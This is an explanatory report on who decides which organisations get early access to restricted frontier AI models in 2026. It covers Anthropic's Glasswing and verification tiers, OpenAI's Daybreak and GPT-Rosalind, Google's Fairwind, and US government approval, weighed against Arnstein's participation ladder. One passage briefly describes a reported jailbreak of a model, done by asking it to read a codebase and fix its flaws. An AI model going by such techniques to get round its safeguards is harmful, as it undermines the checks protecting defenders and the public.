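# Public and worker participation in deciding which organisations get early access to powerful AI

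## What is decided when access is restricted, and what taking part means

A frontier model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model at or near the highest capability yet achieved. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI build these models, and they have usually sold each new one to anyone willing to pay. Since April 2026, developers have often released their strongest models first, and sometimes only, to a short list of organisations approved by the developer, the US government or both. This is one form of restricted access, and an organisation on the list is an early-access partner. People disagree about who should draw up the list. Some would leave it to developers and security officials. Others want published rules that bind whoever chooses, seats for workers' representatives, or a say for the public.

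There is no agreed definition of a frontier model. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines the frontier by capability, sets no threshold for model size or training computation, and treats the boundary as moving with the technology. California's law on frontier models covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the law firm Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Under *Executive Order 14409* (2026), the US federal government instead uses a classified test of hacking ability. A model that took modest computation to train but was very good at hacking could therefore fall under the federal scheme but not the California law.

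Hacking ability is also the main reason developers have given for holding models back. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld its model Claude Mythos Preview from general sale. The announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker remotely crash any machine running that system. People can use the same skill to repair flaws or to break in through them. Anthropic expected similar skill to spread before long, so a limited release would give defenders some time to repair their systems first.

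That head start is valuable, so the choice of who gets it is contentious. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), a security company's edge came mostly from talent, data and infrastructure for decades, and now also comes from access to models. Early access therefore gives a company both protection and a commercial advantage, and it is hard to give one without the other.

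### The five steps of an access decision

"Who gets the model?" sounds like one question. In practice it breaks into five decisions, and different people can take each of them.

1. **Deciding that a model needs restriction.** Anthropic made this decision itself for Mythos Preview. OpenAI restricted a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at the request of the Trump administration, as O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, reported for the Associated Press.
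2. **Setting the selection criteria.** Anthropic publishes some of its own. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) is a scheme through which security professionals apply to use its models with fewer safety blocks. A firm that breaks into clients' systems with their permission, to test them, can qualify for consideration with a recognised accreditation. A smaller firm without one needs, among other things, two certified testers and a business registration at least a year old.
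3. **Naming the organisations.** Criteria seldom settle this by themselves. Anthropic warns applicants to its testing tier that meeting the description does not guarantee approval. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the Trump administration approved the customers.
4. **Fixing what they may do with the model.** Approval under Anthropic's programme covers an organisation's work on its own systems. Work for customers needs a separate approval, and the two higher tiers cap the number of users at 75 and 25.
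5. **Reviewing or removing them.** Anthropic keeps the right to narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Partners can also lose access through no fault of their own. In June 2026 Anthropic took two models offline for everyone, to comply with a government directive that barred foreign nationals from using them.

Outsiders can take part at any of these steps, but a say at one may be worth little without a say at another. If a committee of outsiders votes on the names, but the developer alone has written a criterion that every applicant must employ certified testers, the developer has excluded most small organisations before the committee meets. Conversely, good criteria constrain nobody if officials can ignore them or if applicants cannot find out what they are. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist*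 described membership of the US government's early-access list, the "trusted partner" programme, as among the most sought-after in corporate America, and reported widespread confusion about it.

Proposals for restricted access often cover some steps but postpone the question of who decides. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), for example, would grant access to the most capable systems based on legitimate need, organisational responsibility, technical safeguards and the consequences of misuse. It would also log every use and allow access to be revoked. These criteria are sensible, but somebody still has to judge whether a hospital's need is more legitimate than a bank's.

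There is little experience to draw on. *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) presents an atlas of 131 projects in which affected people could influence an AI system. Their influence was most common in defining the problem, evaluating results and setting up governance, and less common in developing or training the model. The atlas concentrates on public, civic and humanitarian projects, so it is at best indirect evidence about how a company might share decisions over its most valuable product.

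### Degrees of taking part

Efforts to grade participation usually start from *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969), an article about American cities. Sherry Arnstein had advised the federal housing department on Model Cities, a programme that funded renewal planning in poor neighbourhoods. The article defines participation as a redistribution of power and arranges its forms on eight rungs. Arnstein did not count the bottom two, manipulation and therapy, as participation, because officials used them to win residents' support or correct their attitudes. She called the next three, informing, consultation and placation, tokenism. Only the top three, partnership, delegated power and citizen control, gave residents real power over the result.

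For decisions about access, five degrees are enough, and her article has a case for each.

Being informed is the weakest form of participation. In Providence, Rhode Island, elected residents met to discuss where to put six playgrounds for small children. The neighbourhood was half black and half white, but the city proposed four playgrounds for the white district and two for the black one. When black representatives objected, an official gave a long technical account of land costs that most of them could not follow, and the meeting endorsed the plan. A developer that publishes its list of partners after choosing them is informing people in this sense.

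Consultation means asking people for their views while keeping the power to decide. Planners in Denver assumed that residents needed lessons in shopping because local shopkeepers were overcharging them. The residents explained that those shops also gave credit and cashed their welfare cheques, and the two sides agreed to set up credit institutions instead. In New Haven, Connecticut, officials asked a hostile crowd for a show of hands on each item of a plan that residents had not helped write, and told them that the meeting was itself participation. Both cities consulted residents, but only the Denver planners were prepared to change their minds, and the procedure did not require them to.

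Representation is a seat, with or without a vote, in the body that decides. Arnstein's example is the practice of putting a few hand-picked poor residents on the boards of local anti-poverty agencies. They answered to no constituency, and the established members could outvote them, so she classed this as placation. I̶n̶ ̶P̶h̶i̶l̶a̶d̶e̶l̶p̶h̶i̶a̶

 residents bargained for something stronger, a joint decision. Their council held five of the eleven seats on the policy committee, which is still a minority. Its strength came from two other terms of the agreement. No plan could go to the city council until the residents had reviewed it and both sides had settled their differences, and the residents received more than $20,000 a month to pay organisers and planners of their own.

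The last degree is a veto. In Richmond, California, the city council agreed that citizens could veto its decisions in turn, but the terms were ambiguous and nobody had tested them when Arnstein wrote. Her evidence is weakest for this degree. A veto also gives only the power to block, so a workers' body with a veto over names could keep a firm off an access list but could not add a hospital to it.

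Arnstein acknowledged the ladder's limits. She designed it to be provocative, thought real programmes might need 150 rungs, and recognised that neither the powerful nor the powerless form a single bloc. She also left out the obstacles to participation, including the difficulty of organising a group that represents people and answers to them. This is probably harder for AI, because the residents she wrote about lived in a defined neighbourhood, while the people affected by an access decision may have nothing else in common.

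A newer scale drops the assumption that higher is better. In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024) grade AI organisations from level 0, where the organisation decides alone, to level 5, where a democratic system also controls when and how people decide. They warn that moving up the scale can bind an organisation to a poor decision if the participants are uninformed or unrepresentative. A company can be at different levels for different decisions. In their example, decisions about releasing a model are at level 2, where a public process writes the decision and it takes effect unless the company uses an agreed procedure to amend or veto it. The company holds this veto, whereas citizens held the one in Richmond, so a promise of "a veto" means little unless it specifies who holds it.

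Most of what AI companies now offer would rank low on either scale. *The urban right to AI* (2026) places user surveys, one-off consultations and transparency reports in Arnstein's tokenistic middle, because they create no enforceable right to influence anything. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) makes a similar criticism of the document setting out the values Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, arguing that a company can explain its principles at length and still be the only party that chose them. Similarly, publishing selection criteria helps applicants prepare but gives them no say in what the criteria are.

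### Three things people call "democratic"

Arguments about access often go wrong over the word "democratisation". In *Democratising AI*, Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) found that AI companies use it in four senses: wider use, wider involvement in development, wider sharing of profits and wider influence over governance. Involvement in development has little to do with who gets access, but the other three senses are relevant if "profits" is taken to include benefits of every kind.

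When companies talk about democratising AI, they usually mean letting more people use it. OpenAI lists "democratized access" as the first principle of its programme for security professionals, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*, by which it means access based on objective criteria and identity checks. This could give thousands more people access to the model without involving anyone outside OpenAI in writing the criteria.

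A model that very few people use can also benefit many others. Seger and colleagues give the example of an AI system for discovering drugs that could also be used to discover poisons. A designated user could run it under tight control, while the medicines went to anyone who needed them. Similarly, when one partner uses a model to fix a flaw in a widely used program, the repair also protects people who have never heard of the model.

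Involving more people in the decision is another form of participation, and Seger and colleagues give it priority over the others. They think wider access is valuable only if it serves the interests of the people it affects, who might reasonably choose to restrict it, or even to license particular organisations to use or study a risky model. Limiting access to three organisations could therefore be democratic, and selling it to anyone could be undemocratic. The argument depends heavily on having a process that reveals what people want, and Seger and colleagues concede that a process whose participants select themselves has only a weak claim to legitimacy.

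### Using a model and testing it

Some organisations get early access to a model to use it, and others to test whether it is safe. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named seventeen companies that had signed up to support the company's access programme, including Bank of America, Cisco and Goldman Sachs. It separately reported that OpenAI had given a model to two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, so that they could evaluate its hacking abilities and safeguards.

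A bank that uses a model early gains security and perhaps an edge over its rivals. A tester produces findings, and may conclude that nobody should have the model yet. The two roles can overlap, since OpenAI also expects to learn from how its partners use the model. Even so, being a tester gives an organisation no say over which companies become users, and its findings need not reach anyone else. Earlier agreements gave the US standards agency access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing.

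### An invented example: five applicants, three places

In this hypothetical case, a developer has a new model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software and can also do long stretches of office work. The developer will not put the model on general sale yet. It can supervise only three outside organisations, and five apply for early access.

- **A large bank.** It has hundreds of security engineers and could start tomorrow. Millions of customers depend on it, though it can also afford other protection.
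- **A non-profit that maintains widely used software.** Thousands of companies build its free code into their products, so one repair would reach all of them. It has a handful of paid staff.
- **A regional hospital group.** Its systems are old and an attack could stop operations, but it has few technical staff to act on whatever the model finds.
- **An outsourcing firm.** It processes claims for insurers and holds a great deal of private data. It wants to secure its systems, and it would also use the model to replace its claims handlers.
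- **A power utility in an allied country.** A failure of its grid would be as serious as one at home, but its customers do not vote in the developer's country.

Who gets access first depends a good deal on the criteria. A developer that ranks applicants by readiness would start with the bank. One that ranks them by how many others gain from each repair would probably start with the non-profit. The hospital group has a strong case if applicants are ranked by how badly an attack would hurt people who have no other defence. None of these rankings is obviously wrong, and technical skill alone will not settle which to use.

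For the outsourcing firm, the conditions of use may matter more than whether it is admitted. The developer could admit the firm for security work and forbid it to use the model on claims, but the claims handlers would then depend on someone enforcing that condition. Anthropic's real programme bans extortion and election interference in every tier, but does not list replacing staff as a banned use. A government order barring foreign nationals, like the one of June 2026, would exclude the utility however good its application was.

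The claims handlers, the hospital's patients and the utility's customers have not applied for early access. Under the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it, so all of these people would have some part in choosing the three organisations.

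## How Anthropic and OpenAI choose early users

In April 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI used different methods to choose early users. Anthropic chose its first partners privately and named some of them when it announced the model. OpenAI invited people who defend computer systems to apply and set out to verify their identities. By December, both companies were taking applications for several tiers of access, and their methods had become much more similar.

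### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April with eleven named outside partners. Nine were large technology or security companies: Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services, Apple, NVIDIA, Broadcom, Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike. The other two were JPMorganChase, the only bank, and the Linux Foundation, which supports freely shared software and was the only non-profit. Many partners had already been using Claude Mythos Preview for several weeks, so Anthropic had chosen them before the public knew about the selection.

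Anthropic's reason for choosing the group as a whole was that the partners' systems make up a very large share of what attackers could target. The announcement does not explain why Anthropic picked these eleven, which others it considered, or who in the company decided.

More than 40 further organisations received access at the same time. Anthropic said they build or maintain critical software infrastructure but did not name them, so roughly four in five of the first partners were anonymous. There may be a good reason for this, since attackers might want to know which organisations are repairing serious flaws. But customers and employees of those organisations could not tell from the announcement that they were affected.

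Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in usage credits for the partners and other participants, but did not publish how it would divide them. After the trial period, participants would pay $25 for every million tokens (fragments of words) that the model reads and $125 for every million it writes. At those prices, a scan that reads 100 million tokens of code and writes 10 million tokens of findings costs $3,750. That is a small expense for a bank, but it might be a significant one for a volunteer project that wanted to repeat the scan for each new version. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were both partners and sellers, because participants could use the model through their cloud services.

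Maintainers of open-source software, which anyone may read and reuse, could apply straight away through a separate route called Claude for Open Source. Anthropic also donated $4 million to foundations that support such software. It told other security professionals that they could apply to a later programme. It promised to report publicly within 90 days on the flaws partners had fixed and the lessons they had learned, but did not promise to explain how it had chosen the partners. It also suggested that an independent body might eventually take over work of this kind.

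Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the second round on 2 June, adding about 150 organisations based in more than 15 countries. They included suppliers of power, water, healthcare and communications, which the first round had mostly missed. Anthropic gave a more specific reason this time, saying that a successful attack on any of the new partners' software could be catastrophic. It estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people.

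That estimate is the closest thing to a selection criterion that Anthropic published for Glasswing. It is a reasonable way to ration something scarce, but it is of little use to an organisation hoping to join, because Anthropic did not publish how it made the estimates. Anthropic also said only that "most" partners met the criterion, so it may have chosen some on other grounds. Counting the people affected gives priority to attacks that would reach many people over attacks that would harm fewer people more severely. The regional hospital group in the invented example would fall far short of 100 million, however dangerous an attack might be for its patients.

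Each new organisation also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it could use the model. The announcement did not list these requirements or name the organisations. 9to5Mac, citing the Financial Times, reported that Samsung and NATO were among them. Glasswing now had about 200 members, while Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced security tools.

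Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5 as a version of Mythos 5 that anyone could use, with blocks on security work that could help attackers as well as defenders. Over the summer, the privilege of Glasswing members therefore narrowed from exclusive use of a model to use of one without those blocks. Anthropic also began working with security companies to build Mythos 5 into their products. Their customers might receive a finished repair without being able to give the model instructions, which makes misuse harder. Anthropic chooses the security companies, and they choose their customers.

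StateScoop reported that Anthropic had also committed up to $15 million in credits to help American state, local, tribal and territorial governments defend their systems, and that smaller governments could apply.

### The Cyber Verification Program

On 6 October Anthropic began accepting applications for access to its Mythos models through an enlarged Cyber Verification Program. The programme's rules are far more detailed than anything Anthropic published for Glasswing. All three tiers include the company's most capable models, but they differ in how much security work the models' safeguards allow.

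Defense Access is the easiest to enter and covers work such as analysing malicious software and confirming that a suspected flaw is real. Individuals with a paid account can apply, but they must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations must supply their legal name, address and registration number. They must also confirm that their staff log in with more than a password and that the organisation replaces the access keys its programs use at least every seven days. Anthropic aims to answer applications within two days. From 15 December it will require stronger logins and stop accepting long-lived keys.

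Red Team Access is for organisations whose staff attack systems, with permission, to find weaknesses. Applicants must run background checks and use devices that the organisation controls. An in-house team must show that its employer has a serious security programme, for example through a recognised certificate or a scheme that has been paying outsiders to report flaws for at least a year. It must also show its own skill through professional certificates, published work or a redacted test report. A specialist testing firm needs either an accreditation or public credit for a flaw it discovered recently. Decisions are meant to take two weeks, but high demand has slowed reviews.

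Specialized Access covers tests of systems such as flight software, power grids and transfers between banks. An organisation must list the work it cannot do in the Red Team tier and show that it has authority to test these systems. Anthropic reviews applications with the US government and sets no target for how long a review takes.

Running critical infrastructure does not by itself qualify an organisation for Specialized Access. However, under the October version of Anthropic's rules, Glasswing members get that access to current models without a new approval. Anthropic admitted most of the June group because an attack on them could hurt a great many people, whereas it admits newcomers because of the kind of testing they do. A water company that joined in June could therefore have access that an identical company would be refused today.

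Under the October rules, Anthropic might also refuse an organisation because its main business lay outside defence or because Anthropic could not confirm its identity. Requirements would rise with the tier. Anthropic would also consider the applicant's legal environment, including the risk that somebody could compel it to hand over access, and would be more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These last two considerations involve political judgement as well as technical knowledge, and the rules give an applicant no way to find out how Anthropic has assessed its country or clients. The version in force in early December leaves out this list of factors.

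An applicant who qualifies for a lower tier gets that tier while Anthropic continues its review. A refused applicant can reapply to Anthropic after seven days, which the company recommends if something has changed or the evidence is stronger. The rules do not commit Anthropic to explaining a refusal, and they describe no appeal to anyone outside the company.

### OpenAI's trusted access and Daybreak

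OpenAI was using both open application and selection by invitation two months before Glasswing. In February 2026 it began a pilot that relaxed some safeguards for people who verified their identity, as OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains. It also ran an invitation-only programme for researchers and teams who wanted more capable or more permissive models.

A week after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI expanded the scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it wanted methods that "avoid arbitrarily deciding who gets access for legitimate use" and did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Instead it would rely on checks that it planned to automate over time. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*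 (2026) contrasted this approach with Anthropic's. OpenAI did not mention Anthropic, but in the essay *Can Glasswing Stop the AI Backlash?*, a consultant who had a small part in designing Meta's Oversight Board read OpenAI's remarks as indirect criticism of Anthropic for hand-picking its partners.

The contrast was only partial, because OpenAI said in the same announcement that it was releasing GPT-5.4-Cyber first to a limited group of vetted security companies, organisations and researchers. GPT-5.4-Cyber is a version of OpenAI's main model that refuses fewer security requests. Verified applicants got existing models with fewer interruptions and could only express interest in the new one.

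Two days later, OpenAI named seventeen companies supporting the scheme but did not say which of them had GPT-5.4-Cyber. It described the group as firms already known worldwide for their security work. Eight were banks or other financial firms, and the rest were technology or security companies. None was a hospital, utility or public body. Five of the seventeen (Cisco, CrowdStrike, JPMorgan Chase, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks) were also among Anthropic's eleven.

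The trusted access scheme is now part of Daybreak, a set of security products that OpenAI launched in May, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026). In June OpenAI called trusted access "the governance model for OpenAI Daybreak". OpenAI approves or refuses applications, and gives outsiders no part in the decision.

Since August, Daybreak has had two tiers, Blue, meant for most defenders, and Red, meant for those who test attacks. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of how often models would carry out advanced requests, such as chaining several flaws into a working attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model, completed 1.5% of them with its normal safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which only Red members could use, completed 95.0%. Blue may be enough for ordinary defence,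 but it would be nearly useless to a professional tester. OpenAI had also given GPT-5.6-Cyber to a group of customers before the launch, and the announcement does not explain how it picked them.

Under OpenAI's current rules, adults can apply for Blue as individuals, while Red is open only to businesses and other organisations. OpenAI says some individuals may have Red access as an exception, but nobody can apply for an exception. Using the newest specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires Red access and a further approval. Buying a contract does not guarantee admission at any level.

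OpenAI says it weighs identity and trust checks, risk, the intended use, and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely, but it does not publish how much each factor counts. Identity checks can be fairly objective, but assessing an applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity requires the sort of judgement that OpenAI said in April it hoped to avoid. This factor probably favours organisations that are already large or well connected.

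Individuals must first provide a government ID and undergo the kind of customer checks that banks perform, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. They also need a physical security key for their account. For organisations, OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* form requires identification and a professional use for the model, and asks whether the applicant is a government body or works for one. Daybreak is not available in every region.

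OpenAI tells applicants that its support staff cannot override a failed verification or give details of the checks behind it. It offers some people another attempt, but does not guarantee that it will succeed. OpenAI once found a technical error in its verification process, removed access from the individuals affected, apologised, and told them to reapply under the current rules, with no guarantee of regaining access.

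In a post on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher described being refused access after passing the identity check. Support staff reportedly could not escalate the case. The researcher suspected a software fault, and Anthropic's programme had accepted the same person immediately. This single account cannot show how common such refusals are, but it is consistent with the limits OpenAI describes in its guidance. An automated check can apply the same test to everyone and still leave rejected applicants with nothing they can correct.

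### OpenAI's restricted models for biology

OpenAI also restricts GPT-Rosalind, a family of models for research in biology and medicine, because the same abilities could help someone cause biological harm. At the launch in April, only approved business customers in the United States could use it (OpenAI, *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research*, 2026). The company named Amgen, Moderna, Thermo Fisher Scientific and the Allen Institute among the first. In September it opened access to eligible organisations worldwide.

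The criteria are more explicit here than in Daybreak. According to OpenAI's application form, *Request access*, an organisation must do legitimate research "with clear public benefit", such as improving public health. It must also have a procedure for reporting misconduct, protection against misuse by its own staff, and a named person responsible for safety. It must give access only to people with an approved need. The person applying then goes through an identity check. OpenAI judges whether a research programme benefits the public, and the form mentions no outside reviewer.

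OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* also describes two tiers, Discovery for everyday scientific work under stricter monitoring and Research for work at the frontier of biology. Only a limited set of organisations in the Research tier get the newest model. Laboratories at American universities have their own application route. OpenAI tells applicants who want to question a decision to follow the instructions in the decision notice, or to contact support if the next step is unclear. This is somewhat more helpful than the answer a rejected Daybreak applicant gets, but it is not a right of appeal.

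### How the programmes compare

Google did something similar a few months later. In July it introduced a restricted security model without having published selection criteria (TechRepublic, *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview*, 2026). In September it launched the Fairwind Program, with a newer model and more than 650 partners. The program would prioritise governments and their cybersecurity authorities, operators of critical infrastructure, and companies whose technology many others depend on (Flynn, *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, 2026). Google displayed some partners' logos.

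Organisations apply to join Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* through their Google Cloud account team, so they must already be customers. Google says it checks each applicant's security history and "record of ethical operations", but doesn't define what would count against an applicant. It promises to respond only to eligible partners who meet its criteria.

| Programme | Who picks | Published criteria | Is the list public? | Can one apply? | Reasons or appeal |
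|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing, April | Anthropic | Importance of the partner's software | Eleven outside partners named, over 40 not | Open-source maintainers only, by a separate route | None described |
| Project Glasswing, June | Anthropic, working with existing partners, industry, maintainers and the US government | Catastrophic effect of an attack, for most on over 100 million people; security requirements | No | No general route | None described |
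| Cyber Verification Program | Anthropic, with the US government for the top tier | Detailed evidence and security rules for each tier | No | Yes; individuals for the lowest tier only | General factors published in October; can reapply after seven days; no appeal described |
| Daybreak | OpenAI | Identity, risk, intended use, wider benefit to security | Seventeen supporters of the earlier scheme named; no full list | Yes; individuals for Blue only | Support cannot explain or override a failed identity check |
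| GPT-Rosalind | OpenAI | Public benefit, governance, security | Some customers named | Yes, for organisations and US academic labs | Questions go to support; no appeal described |
| Fairwind | Google | Priority groups, background checks, security terms | Some shown by logo, out of more than 650 | Yes, for Google Cloud customers | None described |

Applications have made the selection criteria more visible. A testing firm reading Anthropic's rules in December could work out what documents to prepare, whereas in April it could only have guessed what Anthropic was looking for. However, Anthropic named more of its partners in April, when it selected them privately, than it has under its later application scheme.

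### Whom the companies consulted

A search in early December 2026 of announcements, application forms and help pages for these programmes from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google found no mention of consulting workers, trade unions or the public about who should get access. The search did not cover every document the companies have issued. Private meetings and contracts would not appear in this material, and companies rewrite help pages, as Anthropic did with its reasons for refusal, so the companies may have consulted people without any public record of it.

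Anthropic reports that before the June expansion it worked for several weeks with existing Glasswing partners, the security industry, open-source maintainers and the US government. It says conversations with the software industry and governments helped shape how the programme grew. These groups know a lot about where software is weak, but some also had a commercial interest in the result, since an existing partner might gain or lose if a rival were admitted. Anthropic did not publish the advice it received or say whether that advice changed the list.

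Both companies have also made broader statements about involving the public. In OpenAI's cybersecurity action plan, its head of national security policy, Sasha Baker, wrote that resilience would require working through democratic institutions as well as broadening access to technology. The commitment is general, and OpenAI's application rules give these institutions no role in approving Daybreak members.

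Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans about AI in general. It carried out the survey in November and December 2025, months before Glasswing began, and published it ten days after the June expansion. The most common fear in every state was that people would lose their jobs to AI, which 64% of respondents shared. None of the selection criteria that Anthropic, OpenAI or Google have published for these programmes covers how an applicant's use of the model would affect the applicant's staff.

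## How governments and regulators came to share in the choice

In April 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI decided for themselves who would use their strongest models first. By the end of June the US government was approving users for both companies. On 2 June President Donald Trump ordered officials to set up a voluntary scheme for reviewing new models and choosing their first users. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export law, which is compulsory, to take two Anthropic models out of use, and then decided who could use one of them again.

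### Executive Order 14409

The order was weeks late because officials had argued over how strict and mandatory the scheme should be, according to Axios's *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The order allows the government up to 30 days with a model before other organisations get it. Officials had earlier considered 90 days, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq.

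The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) contains the full text. It gave officials 60 days to design a framework with AI developers, and outlines what a developer could do under it:

1. **Ask whether its model is a "covered frontier model".** The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, decides this with the classified test of hacking ability.
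2. **Give the government early access.** Officials can use a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer releases it to trusted partners.
3. **Select the trusted partners.** The developer and the government "collaborate" on this, with the aim of promoting "secure innovation" and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure.

That aim is the order's only guidance on selection, and it excludes very few serious applicants. In the invented example, the bank, the software non-profit, the hospital group and the foreign utility could all argue that they met it.

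"Collaborate" is also vague. It could mean that officials comment on a developer's list, strike names from it, or write the list themselves and ask the developer to accept it. The order has no rule for settling disagreements between the two sides about an organisation.

The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, were responsible for designing the framework. They had to consult White House advisers and the Commerce Department, and coordinate with other agencies "as appropriate". The order does not mention the Labor Department, trade unions, patients' or consumers' groups, or a public comment period. Developers are the only people outside government with a stated part in the design.

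A separate part of the order, on organisations with weak defences, told CISA to make security tools easier to obtain for state and local authorities and for operators of critical infrastructure "such as rural hospitals, community banks, and local utilities". The tools could include covered frontier models "where appropriate". This comes closer than most of the companies' criteria to favouring organisations that need help over those best prepared to use a model. However, the order does not make rural hospitals trusted partners, and its last section states that it creates no right enforceable against the government, so a hospital that never heard from CISA could not use the order to demand access.

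### The June suspension

At 5.21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a directive barring every foreign national from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the ban as applying inside and outside the United States, including to the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for all customers.

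Export law helps explain why a rule about foreigners had this effect. Letting a foreign national use controlled technology inside the United States can count as an export, known as a "deemed export". Anthropic would have needed to know the nationality of every user, and it said the recalled model reached hundreds of millions of people.

The non-profit Protect Democracy later sued for records of these events. Its *Complaint* (2026) states that the suspension took effect within ninety minutes and that the government had never before used this export authority to control access to an AI model. The government did not publish the directive, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted.

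Anthropic and the administration disagreed about whether the suspension was justified. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The technique essentially involved asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and concluded that the flaws were minor, already known, and ones that other public models could find. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the administration said that Amazon had raised the problem and Anthropic had failed to take it seriously.

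Amazon was both a partner in Project Glasswing and a seller of access to Mythos Preview. A partner is well placed to notice a fault, so it is reasonable for officials to listen to one. But Amazon's position also gave it a chance to influence everyone else's access, and an organisation without the model would have found it much harder to get that chance.

More than a hundred technology and security executives, from firms including Adobe, Zoom and Google, also tried to influence the decision. They wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross asking them to lift the ban, arguing that it had taken the best models away from defenders, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*. There is no good evidence that the letter changed the outcome. Anthropic and the government were negotiating daily by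 then, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), and those talks probably mattered more.

Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a statutory process that was transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts. It had received a letter without specific reasons and been given some evidence verbally. Organisations that Anthropic turns away could make a similar complaint.

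### The partial return

On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that "certain trusted partners", listed in an annex, could use Mythos 5 again. Anthropic could supply the model without an export licence to these organisations, their foreign employees and its own foreign employees. The controls still applied to all other organisations, and Fable 5 stayed offline.

Semafor reported that more than 100 institutions were approved, including large companies and government agencies. The Commerce Department gave no number, according to GovCon Wire. Anthropic described the institutions as American organisations that "operate and defend critical infrastructure" (quoted in Fatimah, 2026, *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*). Neither Anthropic nor the government published the names or the criteria.

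It is hard to tell how many earlier partners lost their places. Some of Glasswing's 200 or so members were outside the United States, and all of these were excluded if the annex contained only American institutions. The annex may also have included organisations that had never belonged to Glasswing.

Commerce Secretary Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Anthropic likewise says it can withdraw access from members of its own verification programme "at any time". In late June, either Anthropic or Lutnick could therefore end a partner's access to the model, and neither had promised partners a hearing.

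The Commerce Department lifted all export controls on both models on 30 June, eighteen days after imposing them. In return, according to DW, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. The government thus kept some influence over later releases.

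### GPT-5.6 and the dispute over approval

While most of Anthropic's customers were still waiting for access, the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy and Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of approved partners. Axios, which reported the request based on one unnamed source, described it as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. The source said the offices made the request because the model had abilities similar to those of Mythos.

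OpenAI began the limited release on 26 June, the day of Lutnick's letter to Anthropic. About 20 organisations received the model, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. OpenAI did not disclose their names or what kinds of organisation they were. The general release followed on 9 July.

Accounts differ on who chose the 20. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, reported that the government had to clear customers first. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* described approval as case by case, citing The Information's report of what chief executive Sam Altman had told staff. OpenAI was more guarded in its own announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), writing that it was starting with partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". Taken literally,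 this could mean that OpenAI chose the partners and only told officials who they were.

The White House denied that it gave approvals. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) quotes an official's response to a report that OpenAI had received a "green light" for the general release. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said, adding that the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies".

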